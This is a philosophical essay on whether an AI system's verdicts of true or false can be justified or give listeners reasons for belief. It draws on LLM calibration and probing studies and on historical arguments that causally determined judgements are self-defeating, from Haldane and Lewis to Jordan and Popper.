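# The Epistemic Standing of an AI System's Truth Evaluations

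## What a truth evaluation is and what standing it could have

A truth evaluation is an output of an AI system that presents a claim as true, false or probable to some degree. A reader who pastes a news story into a chatbot and asks whether it is accurate wants a truth evaluation, and so does a developer who uses one language model to grade the answers of another. The result is often a verdict, which is an explicit evaluation such as "true", "false" or "80% likely". Users tend to take a verdict as a reason to believe or doubt the claim. Whether they should depends on its epistemic standing, meaning whether the verdict is justified or gives other people a reason to believe the claim.

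An AI system produces limericks and verdicts on truth by the same process. If nothing in that process sets the verdicts apart, it is hard to see why they should have an epistemic standing that limericks lack.

### How a language model produces an output

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the steps. The text is first split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding layer maps each token to a vector, a point in a space of many dimensions. A stack of transformer blocks then updates the vectors, and each block refines how they represent the relations between tokens. A final layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.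 The network's weights, which are numbers set during training, stay the same throughout, so the weights and the input together determine the probability of every possible next token.

A sampling rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Other rules choose at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less probable tokens. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the first pass may yield "David" and the next "Fincher".

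Under greedy decoding, a model's weights and prompt determine a single output. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, with nothing in the context to account for the difference. This randomness does not answer the worry that a causally fixed verdict has no standing, because a random choice among tokens is no more sensitive to who directed a film than a fixed rule is.

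Suppose the model outputs "David Fincher directed Fight Club", the user asks whether that is true, and the model outputs "True". The model produces the second output the same way as the first, except that the input now includes its earlier answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used this two-step procedure and notes that its models had no way to distinguish tokens they had written from tokens a third party had supplied. In that set-up, a model evaluates its own answer as it would any other text.

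### Four things called a truth evaluation

The Fight Club exchange can provide four different things that researchers have treated as the model's view of whether a claim is true.

The simplest truth evaluation is an assertion. "David Fincher directed Fight Club" presents a claim as true without using the word "true". An explicit verdict of "True" comes after the claim and is about it.

A probability is harder to pin down, because there are several ways to get one. The user can ask how confident the model is and receive a number in words, say "75%". A researcher can instead ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers: Keeling and Street give the case of a model that names Fincher in 40 trials, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, from which one might infer a confidence of about 40% in Fincher. Or the researcher can read the probabilities inside the output distribution.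 Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, define a token score for this purpose, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's *n* tokens:

token score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

If "David" has probability 0.5 and "Fincher" has probability 0.98 after "David", the product is 0.49 and the token score, the geometric mean of the two probabilities, is 0.7. One can also give the model the claim, ask "True or False?", and use the probability of the token "True".

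These numbers can disagree, and they may not estimate the same thing. The probability of an answer's tokens is primarily an estimate of which words come next. It can be low because the model's training left the matter open, or because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split the probability although neither is evidence against the other. The probability also depends heavily on the preceding text. Across five open models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, although nothing new had been learned about the answers. A claim about "the model's confidence" therefore needs to specify which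 number is meant and in what context it was measured.

The last of the four is an internal state. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) treats querying a model's output and probing its activations as two ways of using the model to evaluate a statement, and reports that the two sometimes disagree. An activation is not itself an output, and it becomes a truth evaluation only when someone applies a classifier to it.

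Evidence that a model's internal state tracks the truth does not by itself give any standing to the answer the model outputs. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters was given 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half each contained one edit that made the inference invalid. The model answered YES every time. Yet when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the gap between the model's scores for the tokens "YES" and "NO" was wider for the valid one in about 89% of pairs, and a probe on the model's activations ranked the two correctly in about 96%. This is an extreme case, since a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family answered correctly on 93% of trials.

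### Two senses of standing

"Standing" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the verdict is justified, as a detective's conclusion is when she has weighed the evidence properly, or that the verdict gives a listener a reason to believe the claim. *Are language models rational?* (2024) draws a closely related distinction between the model knowing about the world and people coming to know about the world by interacting with the model. People can learn from a model simply because its internal states store the relevant information, whether or not those states amount to knowledge.

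One of the two senses can apply without the other, as with a thermometer. When it reads 26°C, anyone who looks at it has a reason to believe that the room is at 26°C. The thermometer has no justified belief about the room, because it has no beliefs. The observer relies on a correlation between the reading and the temperature. If the temperature had been different, the reading would very probably have been different too.

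For verdicts, elementary probability theory makes this idea exact. A listener who hears "true" should multiply the prior odds of the claim by the ratio

P("true" | the claim is true) / P("true" | the claim is false).

If a source outputs "true" for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the ratio of the two rates is 3. A listener who began at even odds should then move to 3 to 1, or from 50% to 75%, when the source outputs "true". In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the small model output YES for all the valid conclusions and all the spoiled ones. The ratio is 1, so its YES gives a listener no evidence that a conclusion is valid. These calculations don't require the source to have beliefs, understanding or good faith.

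An evaluation can also be justified without giving its audience a reason to believe it. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, may be thoroughly justified and still give no reason for belief to a patient who has good but misleading evidence that the doctor is an impostor. That evidence is a defeater, information that removes or weakens a justification. Here it removes the patient's reason to believe the diagnosis without affecting the doctor's.

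*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an informant, who conveys information, and a mere source, from which an inquirer can glean it. People check a thermometer for calibration, not honesty. Petruzella observes that they treat chatbots differently, arguing with them, demanding consistency, and accepting "you're right, I was mistaken" as a correction. He concludes that people who rely on AI outputs in forming beliefs have already granted them epistemic standing. That seems right for the kind of standing a thermometer has. The argument does not establish much more, because it rests on how users treat chatbots, and they could treat a faulty instrument the same way if it could talk.

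Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* reports that accepted theories of testimony commonly rule out testimony from a speaking artefact. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, also rejects the alternative of classing beliefs acquired from a chatbot with beliefs from instruments. The instrument model does fit chatbots awkwardly. A thermometer measures one quantity, so checking a few readings supports trust in the rest, whereas a chatbot gives verdicts on film credits, drug doses and proofs, and success with one is weak evidence about the others. This makes a listener's reason for trusting a chatbot's verdict harder to assess, but it doesn't show that the listener has no reason.

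### How "true" could add anything

There is an argument that a verdict cannot have any standing beyond that of a plain assertion, and it needs no premises about machines. It comes from deflationism, the view that truth has no hidden nature for philosophers to discover. Frank Ramsey gave an early statement in his contribution to Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927): someone who calls it true that Caesar was murdered is saying only that he was murdered, and the extra words serve for emphasis, for style or to mark a place in an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), an entry revised in 2026, puts the shared idea in an equivalence schema:

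The proposition that *p* is true if, and only if, *p*.

Paul Horwich's minimalism, a prominent current version, takes the instances of this schema as basic. On his account, truth is a property but has no underlying nature, and people need the word "true" mainly to generalise, as in "everything Smith says is true".

In the film example, the model has output "David Fincher directed Fight Club" and, when asked whether that is true, outputs "True". By the schema, this second output amounts to the claim that David Fincher directed Fight Club, so the user has received the same claim twice from the same system. If the first output needed support, the second seems to repeat the claim without supporting it.

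The puzzle remains even if we reject deflationism. Suppose that truth is a substantial relation of correspondence between claims and facts. The verdict then has a richer meaning, that the claim about Fincher corresponds to the facts, but a system that cannot vouch for the claim is no better able to vouch for its correspondence. Deflationists and their opponents both accept the schema; they disagree about whether it captures everything there is to the notion of truth.

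Some verdicts are not equivalent to asserting the claims they evaluate. Ramsey saw that someone who says "he is always right" describes the claims without stating them, and ordinary language has no way to say this without a word like "true". The verdict "everything in this document is true" also covers claims it does not repeat. "80% likely" is not equivalent to the bare claim either, and "false" is equivalent to its denial. But these differences concern what an output expresses, and they leave open why anyone should believe it.

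Distinguishing three aspects of an output resolves this difficulty. The content is what has to be the case for the output to be correct. The act is what the output does in the exchange, such as answering, endorsing or conceding. The process is the chain of causes that produced the output. The equivalence schema concerns only content, so two outputs can have the same content but differ in act and process.

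Whether an output evaluates a claim depends on the act as well as the content. If a user asks for a scene in which a film buff shows off, the model may output "David Fincher directed Fight Club" as a line of dialogue. The line has the same content as it would in a factual answer, but here it belongs to a fiction and evaluates nothing. Deflationists have left room for this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Strawson held that an utterance of "That is true" mainly serves to do something beyond re-asserting the claim. Ramsey concluded that the real problem lies in the nature of judgement or assertion, and Gottlob Frege had treated judging a thought true as a step beyond grasping it. Whether a language model performs acts in anything like this sense is disputed, so for now "act" means the role an output plays in the conversation.

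Process matters more for the listener. When the model answers "Who directed Fight Club?", it has to produce a name. When the user supplies the name and asks whether the claim is true, the same weights process a different input and have to produce "True" or "False". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, distinguish two corresponding ways of scoring an answer. Production-oriented scoring measures how probable the answer is as a reply to the question, and verification-oriented scoring measures how probable "True" is once the answer is given. They also scored the same answers with a probe, which ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any score based on token probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40% across three models. The candidate answers were identical, so the quality of the evaluation depended on the process that produced it.

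So "True" can add something to an assertion with the same content, provided that the process behind it would probably have produced "False" for a false claim. The word itself cannot guarantee that the process meets this condition. Even if the process differs from the one that produced the assertion, the two may not be independent. If the training text often credited the film to the wrong director, the same error could produce both the wrong name and the "True" that endorses it.

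If the main thesis of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* is correct, the string "True" from a model has no meaning, and the model has not evaluated anything. This objection would seriously weaken the claim that a model's verdicts are justified in their own right. It would do less to weaken the listener's reason for relying on them, which requires only that the string be reliably linked to the facts and that the listener know how to interpret it.

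### Three answers

One view is that an AI system's verdicts have no standing of their own. The same weights and sampling rule produce verdicts, limericks and errors, and calling one of these outputs a judgement doesn't change what caused it. On this view, the user who asked about Fight Club should treat "True" like any other text the system generates.

A rival answer is that a verdict has standing if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to give correct results across a stated range of cases. This answer rests on process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, holds in a footnote that AI systems can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentions, as long as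 they reliably track the truth. On this view, having causes doesn't undermine a verdict's standing, since a reliable process is itself a causal process. The drawback is that a model has standing only in the areas where it is reliable. It could have standing for film credits but not for drug doses, so someone has to check its reliability in each area.

On the most demanding answer, verdicts have standing only if the system judges in a fuller sense. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do. This might matter because, according to *Are language models rational?*, truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining, even though both represent the world. A system that only produced likely text would have no state that was mistaken when the text was false. Keeling and Street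 find it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but call the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual ways of measuring confidence might not track credences even if models have them.

The reliability answer and the fuller-sense answer conflict only over whether the verdict itself is justified. A defender of the fuller sense can grant that "True" gives the user a good reason to believe that Fincher directed the film, just as the thermometer gives a reason to believe that the room is warm, and still deny that the model has judged anything. The flat denial of standing is a stronger claim. To rule out the user's reason as well, it needs an argument that a verdict's causal origin alone discredits it, however well the verdict matches the facts.

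## The argument that causally determined judgements have no standing

Philosophers have made this kind of argument about people for more than two thousand years. They argue that if something other than a claim's merits settles what we believe about it, our beliefs deserve no trust. Their usual target was determinism, the view that earlier states of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, earlier causes produced the determinist's belief in it, and critics have inferred that nobody could hold that belief rationally. If this argument succeeds against determinists, it should succeed at least as well against a language model, whose outputs plainly depend on fixed weights and an input.

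### From Epicurus to Jordan

The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave an early version of this argument, which Zanetti (2019) quotes in *Determinism and Judgment*. Epicurus said that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity is in no position to criticise a person who disagrees, because the disagreement must be necessary too. The argument works best against blame, since it seems unfair to blame a person for denying determinism if he could not help it. But we can call a statement false without blaming anyone for it, and an inevitable statement can still be false, just as a stopped clock can show the wrong time even though it could not have shown any other.

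In *Possible Worlds* (1927), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his mental processes, he has no reason to think his beliefs true, and therefore no reason to think that his brain consists of atoms. In 1932 he argued that if chemical processes produce his opinions, the laws of chemistry determine them and the laws of logic do not. This assumes that a process cannot conform to both kinds of law at once. Haldane later retracted the 1932 passage, and the philosopher Karl Popper built his own version of the argument on it. A contributor to the online discussion *Is Determinism self-refuting?* (Pound 2018) quotes the passage.

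C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Miracles*. He was arguing against naturalism, which the chapter he later retitled *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism* describes as the view that everything can be explained, at least in principle, as part of one total system of nature (Lewis, 1947). *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) compares the book's two editions. In the 1947 edition, Lewis stated the rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. He reasoned that naturalism traces every thought to such causes, and so would amount to a proof that there are no proofs. Elsewhere he compared trusting a mind that had no designer to upsetting a milk jug and hoping that the splash will form a map of London.

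The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised the chapter at the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. She objected that Lewis had called all natural causes irrational when most are non-rational. Wishful thinking is an irrational cause because it is known to produce unreasonable beliefs, so someone who traces a belief to it has grounds for doubt. The firing of neurons is non-rational because it is neither good nor bad reasoning, and learning that neurons fired gives no grounds for doubting a belief.

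Anscombe also separated the causes of a belief from its grounds. A detective may believe the butler is guilty because the butler's fingerprints are on the knife, and also because certain neurons fired. The fingerprints are her ground, and the firing of the neurons is part of the cause. Anscombe held that a person's thought is rational if he has good reasons and they really are his reasons, whatever causal account we give of him.

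Lewis accepted the criticism of "irrational". For the 1960 edition he changed the word to "non-rational" in the chapters where it mattered most and, as Smilde shows, built a new argument on the two senses of "because". He kept his conclusion, but he now argued that an act of knowing must be determined by the truth that is known, and he thought that a purely natural process could not meet this condition. Anscombe wrote in 1981 that the revision was an improvement, but that one question it raised, how the grounds of a belief connect with its actual occurrence, still had no answer.

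That question matters because a person can have excellent grounds for a belief but hold it for some other reason. The detective may know about the fingerprints but believe the butler is guilty only because she dislikes him. Her grounds count in favour of what she believes only if they make a difference to whether she believes it.

James Jordan's "Determinism's Dilemma" (1969) is the most carefully worked-out version. *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* (Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, 1972) treats it as typical of recent attempts. Jordan accepted that rational judgements have necessary causal conditions, such as a working brain, but denied that they have sufficient ones. He argued that to accept rationally that they do, we would need to recognise some evidence as trustworthy and see that it supports this conclusion. But if judgements have sufficient causal conditions, prior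 conditions also settle what we recognise as trustworthy and what we accept as support, and those conditions have "no assured congruence" with the merits of the case. We might still believe something true, but only by luck. Jordan concluded that nobody could then know any argument to be sound, including an argument for determinism. His version therefore applies to the standards by which people check their beliefs as well as to the beliefs themselves.

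### The argument restated for an AI system

Applied to an AI system, the argument runs as follows.

1. Prior causes fix every output of the system, verdicts included.
2. Those causes operate whether or not the claim under evaluation is true.
3. A judgement with such causes is right only by luck.
4. So a verdict has no more standing than any other output.

The argument's last step assumes that a judgement has no standing if it is right only by luck, which seems fair. If someone flips a coin to decide whether Fincher directed Fight Club, and it lands on the right answer, the flip gives us no reason to believe that answer.

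Premise 1 is more secure for a language model than for a person. Philosophers and physicists dispute whether human judgements have sufficient causes. Under greedy decoding, a model's weights and input determine its output, and we can establish this without settling whether the universe is deterministic. The premise appears to fail when the program samples tokens at random.

### Why random sampling does not help

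When a model samples at a temperature above zero, it might have output "False" where it output "True". This appears to answer the objection that its verdict could not have been different, but the possibility of a different result is as much a possibility of going wrong as of going right. According to Magill (1992), in *Epicurus, determinism and the security of knowledge*, the philosopher Ted Honderich took the real force of Epicurus's argument to be that necessity shuts us out of inquiries that might have corrected our mistakes. That reading supports the hope that sampling helps. Magill replies that undetermined inquirers may miss discoveries that determined inquirers could not have failed to make.

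A simple calculation supports Magill. Suppose a model must output "True" or "False", and it gives "True" a probability of 0.8 after every true claim and 0.2 after every false one. It is always right under greedy decoding and wrong a fifth of the time under sampling. If it instead gives "True" a probability of 0.6 after every claim, true or false, then under either decoding rule an output of "True" is no evidence that the claim is true.

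Sampling can sometimes do better than greedy decoding. Suppose that the probability of "True" is 0.9 after true claims and 0.6 after false ones. Greedy decoding then yields "True" for every claim, so the verdict is useless. Under sampling, "True" is 1.5 times as likely after a true claim as after a false one. But the weights and the input, not the random draw, fix both probabilities, and someone who read them directly and accepted only claims scoring above 0.75 would never be wrong. A sampled verdict gives a listener reason for belief because it carries some of that information.

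Most software also draws its "random" numbers from a deterministic algorithm, so premise 1 is usually true. Where it is false, a critic can replace it with the premise that prior causes and chance together fix every output, and the rest of the argument works equally well. Boyle and colleagues likewise allow that events in nature may be undetermined without giving people a choice among them.

### Causes that depend on the facts

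On one reading, premise 2 is obviously true. The processor multiplies numbers in the same way whether the claim is true or false, and Fincher plays no part in the calculation. But the argument needs a stronger premise, that the model would have output "True" even if the claim had been false. This does not follow from the weaker reading, because the facts may have helped to shape the causes of the output. Fincher directed the film, so reviewers named him as the director, and developers trained language models on such text. If someone else had directed it, reviewers would have named that person, and the model would probably have had different weights.

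Confusing the two readings is like confusing determinism with fatalism. Smith's *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments* explains the difference with the story of Oedipus. A fatalist thinks that Oedipus will meet his fate regardless of what he believes or does, whereas a determinist thinks that what happens to him follows from earlier conditions, which can include his beliefs and his attempts to escape. The stronger reading of premise 2, that the system will output "True" whatever the facts are, is a kind of fatalism about verdicts, and causal determination does not imply it.

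Mathematical claims need a slightly different test, because it makes little sense to ask what a model would have output if 7 × 8 had not been 56. We can instead ask what the same process outputs for similar false claims, such as "7 × 8 = 54". If it outputs "True" for those as well, premise 2 holds for that system.

Villuri and colleagues' small model answered YES to every conclusion, valid or not, so its YES was no evidence of validity. The larger model of the same family was right 93% of the time. If half of the conclusions it judged were valid, it was at least seven times as likely to answer YES to a valid conclusion as to an invalid one. Both models are networks with fixed weights, so causal determination cannot explain why one model's YES is evidence and the other's is not.

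*The Strange Case of Dr. DeVille or, Determinism and Rationality* defends the argument with a story that closely resembles the machine case. Sam, a student, has to judge whether various arguments are valid. Dr DeVille has wired him to a device that produces all his judgements, including any second thoughts, and makes each of them seem evident. DeVille tells Sam that the device works without regard to truth. Even if most of Sam's judgements happen to be correct, he cannot rationally trust them. The essay concludes that if determinism is true, we are all always in Sam's position.

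In the story, however, the device both fixes Sam's judgements and does so regardless of whether they are true. Suppose DeVille had credibly told him that the device makes people accept valid arguments and reject invalid ones. Sam still could not judge otherwise, but he would have a reason to trust his judgements. In the original story, learning that the device worked regardless of truth undermined his trust. That information is a defeater, and determinism alone does not supply it.

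The essay rejects something like this reply in a note, arguing that even intrinsically rational processes would leave us no better off, because we could not review or control them from outside. This is a difficulty for Sam, whose attempts to check the device depend on the device itself. It is much less of a difficulty for DeVille, who can compare Sam's judgements with an answer key and count the errors. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts is in DeVille's position.

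### Luck, compulsion and evidence

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum attacked premise 3, the step from causes to luck. Boyle and colleagues report his charge that arguments like Jordan's confuse causation with compulsion. Someone who signs a confession at gunpoint acts under compulsion, because the threat makes them sign whatever the evidence. The detective's belief also has causes, but they may include her awareness of the fingerprints, and without the fingerprints she would not have formed it. Grünbaum held that true and false beliefs both have causes, and that a belief is warranted when a person holds it in response to awareness of supporting evidence. He added that a belief without definite causes would be arbitrary, and that we would have no reason to accept it as a description of the world.

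Grünbaum's reply also answers the question that Anscombe thought Lewis had left open, which is how grounds can have a causal role. The detective's ground affects her belief because her awareness of it is one of the belief's causes. A defender of Lewis may object that this leaves out her insight into why the fingerprints count as evidence. The objection is a fair reason to want a fuller account of reasoning, but it does not show that a caused belief is true only by luck.

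A language model may have no awareness of anything, so the reply does not carry over unchanged, but the requirement that evidence make a difference does. If a user pastes the film's credits above the question, the probability of "True" should rise if the credits name Fincher and fall if they name Sofia Coppola. The change must come from the evidence, since other input can also affect the output. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token scores rose without any new evidence. In Anscombe's terms, a turn of phrase that pushes a model towards "True" regardless of the facts would be the counterpart of an irrational cause, and finding one would be a reason to distrust the verdict. The multiplication of numbers inside the network is non-rational, and finding it there is not a reason for distrust.

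Jordan answered objections of this sort in a reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer saw no conflict between believing something because of a brain process and believing it for good reasons, and he pointed out that a calculating machine follows causal and logical laws at once. Jordan replied that he had never assumed a conflict between reasons and causes. He had claimed only that if causes determine our assessments, we cannot know or rationally believe that any of them is correct. Boyle and colleagues find this reply unconvincing, because that conditional claim is true only if the conflict exists.

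In his answer about the calculator, Jordan said that people build calculators to conform to standards of correct arithmetic. But if we are determined as calculators are, he argued, we have no way to find out whether our own beliefs conform to any standard, and we could recognise our mistakes only by accident. Boyle and colleagues reply that Jordan again assumes what he has to prove, that awareness of evidence cannot be among the causes that change a belief. If he asks how we came to have a capacity for truth at all, a determinist can look for a causal explanation, for example in its value for survival.

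Boyle and colleagues think Jordan is right about one thing. Ayer had shown that reasons can be adequate whatever causes a belief, but the dispute was about how we could come to know that they are adequate. Boyle and colleagues still conclude that each side has assumed its own answer to the question of whether good reasons can be causally determined.

The anti-determinist has the heavier burden of proof, though. Jordan claims that a determined judgement can be correct only by chance. To block that claim, Grünbaum needs only to describe one way it could be correct other than by chance, and the detective's response to the fingerprints is an example. Smith makes the related point that a determinist who merely states a position cannot be begging the question, because that is a fault in an argument. The anti-determinist does claim to have a refutation, and so needs independent grounds for thinking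 that reasoning and determinism conflict.

Jordan says that causes have no assured connection with the merits of a claim. This means only that nothing guarantees a correct result, and it doesn't follow that a correct result is luck. A good thermometer isn't guaranteed to be right tomorrow, but if it is right, that will hardly be luck.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland made the same kind of reply in "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?" (1981). She was answering the neuroscientist John Eccles, who held that if determinism were true, a denial of free will would be a conditioned nervous system's automatic response and not part of a rational argument. According to Smith, who quotes her, Churchland replied that determinism allows that people reason but implies that their reasoning has causes, and that Eccles would have to show that acting for a reason is uncaused behaviour.

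She compared Eccles to a vitalist, someone who believes that living things need a vital spirit. The vitalist might argue that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must be dead, and so unable to deny anything. The argument fails because it assumes the theory of life that the opponent rejects. Eccles similarly assumes the theory of reasoning that determinists reject.

Smith agrees that Eccles begs the question but thinks that Churchland misdescribes her opponents. An anti-determinist can accept that free actions have causes and deny only that those causes are sufficient for them. Jordan's position fits this description. Smith also denies that the vitalist comparison discredits every argument of this form, since anyone who asserts that nothing exists does refute himself. Both corrections are reasonable, but they leave premise 3 unsupported.

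### Arguments from norms and obligations

Boyle and colleagues thought that determinism was self-defeating for a different reason, which does not depend on luck. They use "determinism" for any view on which people are always mistaken to believe that they choose freely. Such a view is a hypothesis, and its defenders prefer it partly because it is simpler, since it leaves out free choice, which they consider an unnecessary extra factor. These defenders are relying on a rule that one ought not to complicate an explanation without reason. This rule is a norm, which people can break, unlike a law of nature.

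A determinist can try to explain the norm causally, perhaps as a habit that helps organisms survive. But the opponent's claim that we ought to reject determinism then has the same kind of explanation, and the determinist can no longer rule it out. To rule it out, the determinist needs a norm that has force without acting as a determining cause. Something must then explain whether people follow or break this norm, and Boyle and colleagues call it free choice. They claim to have shown that someone can choose freely, but not that anyone has ever done so.

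The argument's weak point is its inference that judgements have equal force if they have the same kind of explanation. Two models may be causally determined to give opposite verdicts on the same claim, even though the evidence supports only one. Smith makes a similar objection to the book in which Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen later developed the argument. A determinist can reject free choice because it is false or poorly supported, without claiming that it violates a norm of rationality. Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little bearing on AI verdicts, because it concerns whether people can choose and does not address how often a system that cannot choose will label claims correctly.

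The philosopher Robert Lockie revived the self-defeat argument in *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018) and based it on epistemic obligation, the duties that people have as inquirers. In the sense he uses here, people are justified if they have done their duty as they see it. One of his examples is a lazy detective who fails to seal a crime scene, contaminates DNA evidence and skimps on witness statements. The detective sincerely believes that he has found the murderer, and he may have had no control over the final step to that belief. He is still unjustified because of how he conducted the inquiry. Zanetti gives Lockie's argument in five premises, with "justified" and "unjustified" always in this sense:

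1. If determinism is true, no one can do otherwise.
2. We can hold people unjustified only if they were able to reason otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, we can hold no one unjustified.
4. If we can hold no one unjustified, then no one is justified either.
5. If no one is ever justified, then belief in determinism is not justified.

It follows that if determinism is true, belief in it is not justified. Zanetti points out that this need not trouble a determinist, who can say that the belief is well supported by evidence or comes from a reliable process. To show that determinism is self-defeating, Lockie needs the further premise that anyone who judges determinism to be true is thereby committed to the existence of epistemic obligations.

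Zanetti tests this premise by asking what a person can rationally deny while making a judgement. The detective cannot rationally judge that the suspect is guilty and also that he has no evidence for it. Nor can he comfortably add that his inquiry was careless, since he might then have missed something. But he can consistently judge that the suspect is guilty, that his evidence is good and that he was careful, while denying that he had any obligation to be careful. The same reasoning applies to Lockie's most basic obligation, to aim at the truth. An archer can aim at the centre of the target without thinking that she has a duty to. Zanetti concludes that a judgement commits the person who makes it to being correct and to having good evidence, and that neither commitment requires an obligation.

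He adds that even if Lockie's argument had succeeded, it would have shown only that we cannot help presupposing our freedom when we judge. We might still have good evidence that the presupposition is false.

A language model to which nobody ascribes obligations cannot neglect a duty to inquire carefully, so we cannot hold it unjustified in Lockie's sense. His fourth premise implies that it is not justified either. This result does not depend on causal determination, since it would be the same for a system whose outputs were random. A thermometer has no duties either, yet people learn the temperature from it. Zanetti notes that Lockie accepts a second notion of justification that does not depend on duties. Lockie's argument would therefore deny the model's verdicts only a kind of justification that they could not have had anyway, because the model has no duties.

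We can also criticise a system's outputs by some standards even if the system has no obligations. "False" is an incorrect verdict on a true claim, whether or not the model was obliged to get it right. The people who develop and use the system do have obligations. A developer who tests a model carelessly resembles Lockie's detective, as does a user who repeats an unchecked verdict about a drug dose, even if the verdict turns out to be true.

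### Turning the argument on those who make it

The argument has so far been applied to an AI system, but its premises are not specific to AI. Knaster (1986), in *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself*, states the general consequence that if determinism is true, we cannot claim to know the truth of any proposition. These propositions include the argument's own premises. If a critic tells a user to ignore a model's verdict because it was causally determined, and the critic's own judgements have sufficient causes, then by the same argument his advice has no standing either.

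The same goes for a machine. A model asked whether its verdicts deserve trust might output "No, because prior causes determine them". If the argument is sound, this output has no standing and gives the user no reason for distrust. If the argument is unsound, the output gives a bad reason. The user can still examine the argument herself, but if her judgements are determined, the argument applies to her assessment too.

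None of this proves that determinism is false or that the argument is unsound, since a view can be true even if nobody could rationally hold it. A thorough sceptic might also accept that no judgement has standing, including the sceptic's own. Smith describes scepticism of this sort as a medicine that destroys itself along with the disease. But such a sceptic has no reason to trust a human fact-checker more than a chatbot.

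Critics who want to dismiss only the machine's verdicts have to exempt human judgements. They might claim that human reasoning is free, but their case against the model then depends on a disputed theory of free will. They also have to explain why free judgements are more likely to be true, since Magill's point about undetermined inquirers applies to free ones as well. Alternatively, they can agree with Grünbaum that human judgements have sufficient causes, but causes of the right kind, because evidence is among them. They then give up the claim that determined judgements are right only by luck, and have to find out what kind of causes the model's verdicts have.

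## Whether design or training can tie a machine's verdicts to the truth

A pocket calculator is a simple machine whose causes are clearly of the right kind. When someone enters 7 × 8, it displays 56. Physics determines every voltage inside it, yet the answer is also correct by the rules of arithmetic. A circuit that adds two binary digits shows how this is possible. It has two input wires and two output wires. One output goes high when exactly one input is high, and the other when both are. If we read high as 1 and low as 0, the outputs give the sum, so 1 + 1 yields 10, which is binary for two. The designer chose, from all the circuits that physics allows, one whose voltages match the sums.

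Ayer had such a machine in mind when he denied that causes rule out reasons. Boyle and colleagues report that he conceded he would think differently if his brain were built differently.

Haldane eventually used the same example, but he gave up his conclusion years before he found the fault in his argument. In *Why I am a Materialist*, Haldane (1940) recalled that some fifteen years earlier he had seen no guarantee that his thoughts were logical if they depended on chemistry, and had reluctantly adopted the view that mind comes before matter. He credited Engels, Lenin and newer science with removing the difficulty. Much of the science he cited concerns perception. For instance, physiologists had found that a nerve fibre for pressure fires faster as the pressure grows, so its firing rate varies with a fact outside the nerve.

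That helps explain how a sensation can track an object, but not why a step of reasoning should be valid. In *Haldane vs. Haldane*, Reppert (2023) observes that the 1940 essay never rebutted the specific argument of 1927, and he seems to be right. Haldane rebutted it in 1954, in "I Repent an Error", after Lewis had quoted him in *Miracles*. According to Benjamin Fain's summary, which Reppert quotes, Haldane pointed out that computers obey the laws of physics and still act in full accordance with logic, and he compared the brain to a computer.

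### Popper's revised argument

Popper agreed that the computer refutes Haldane's original argument, but thought a better version survived. He presented that version in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* as a dialogue between an interactionist, who believes that mind and body act on each other, and a physicalist, who believes that only physical things exist.

The interactionist says that computers follow logic because people designed them to, using a great deal of logical theory. Jordan made much the same point about calculators. The physicalist answers that nobody designed the brain, but natural selection adapted it to its surroundings, and success and failure train it further. He adds that a teacher works on a pupil somewhat as a designer works on a computer. The interactionist accepts most of this. He agrees that a materialist can regard a well-trained brain,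 like a reliable computer, as conforming to both physics and logic.

The interactionist asks what standard computers and brains fail to meet when they make mistakes. The physicalist proposes to build a logical computer and define logic as whatever relation holds between its inputs and outputs. But if that computer broke down, we would want to say that the machine had gone wrong, not that logic had changed. The interactionist adds that two computers can both follow logic however much they differ physically, and that a tiny physical difference can separate a correct machine from a faulty one.

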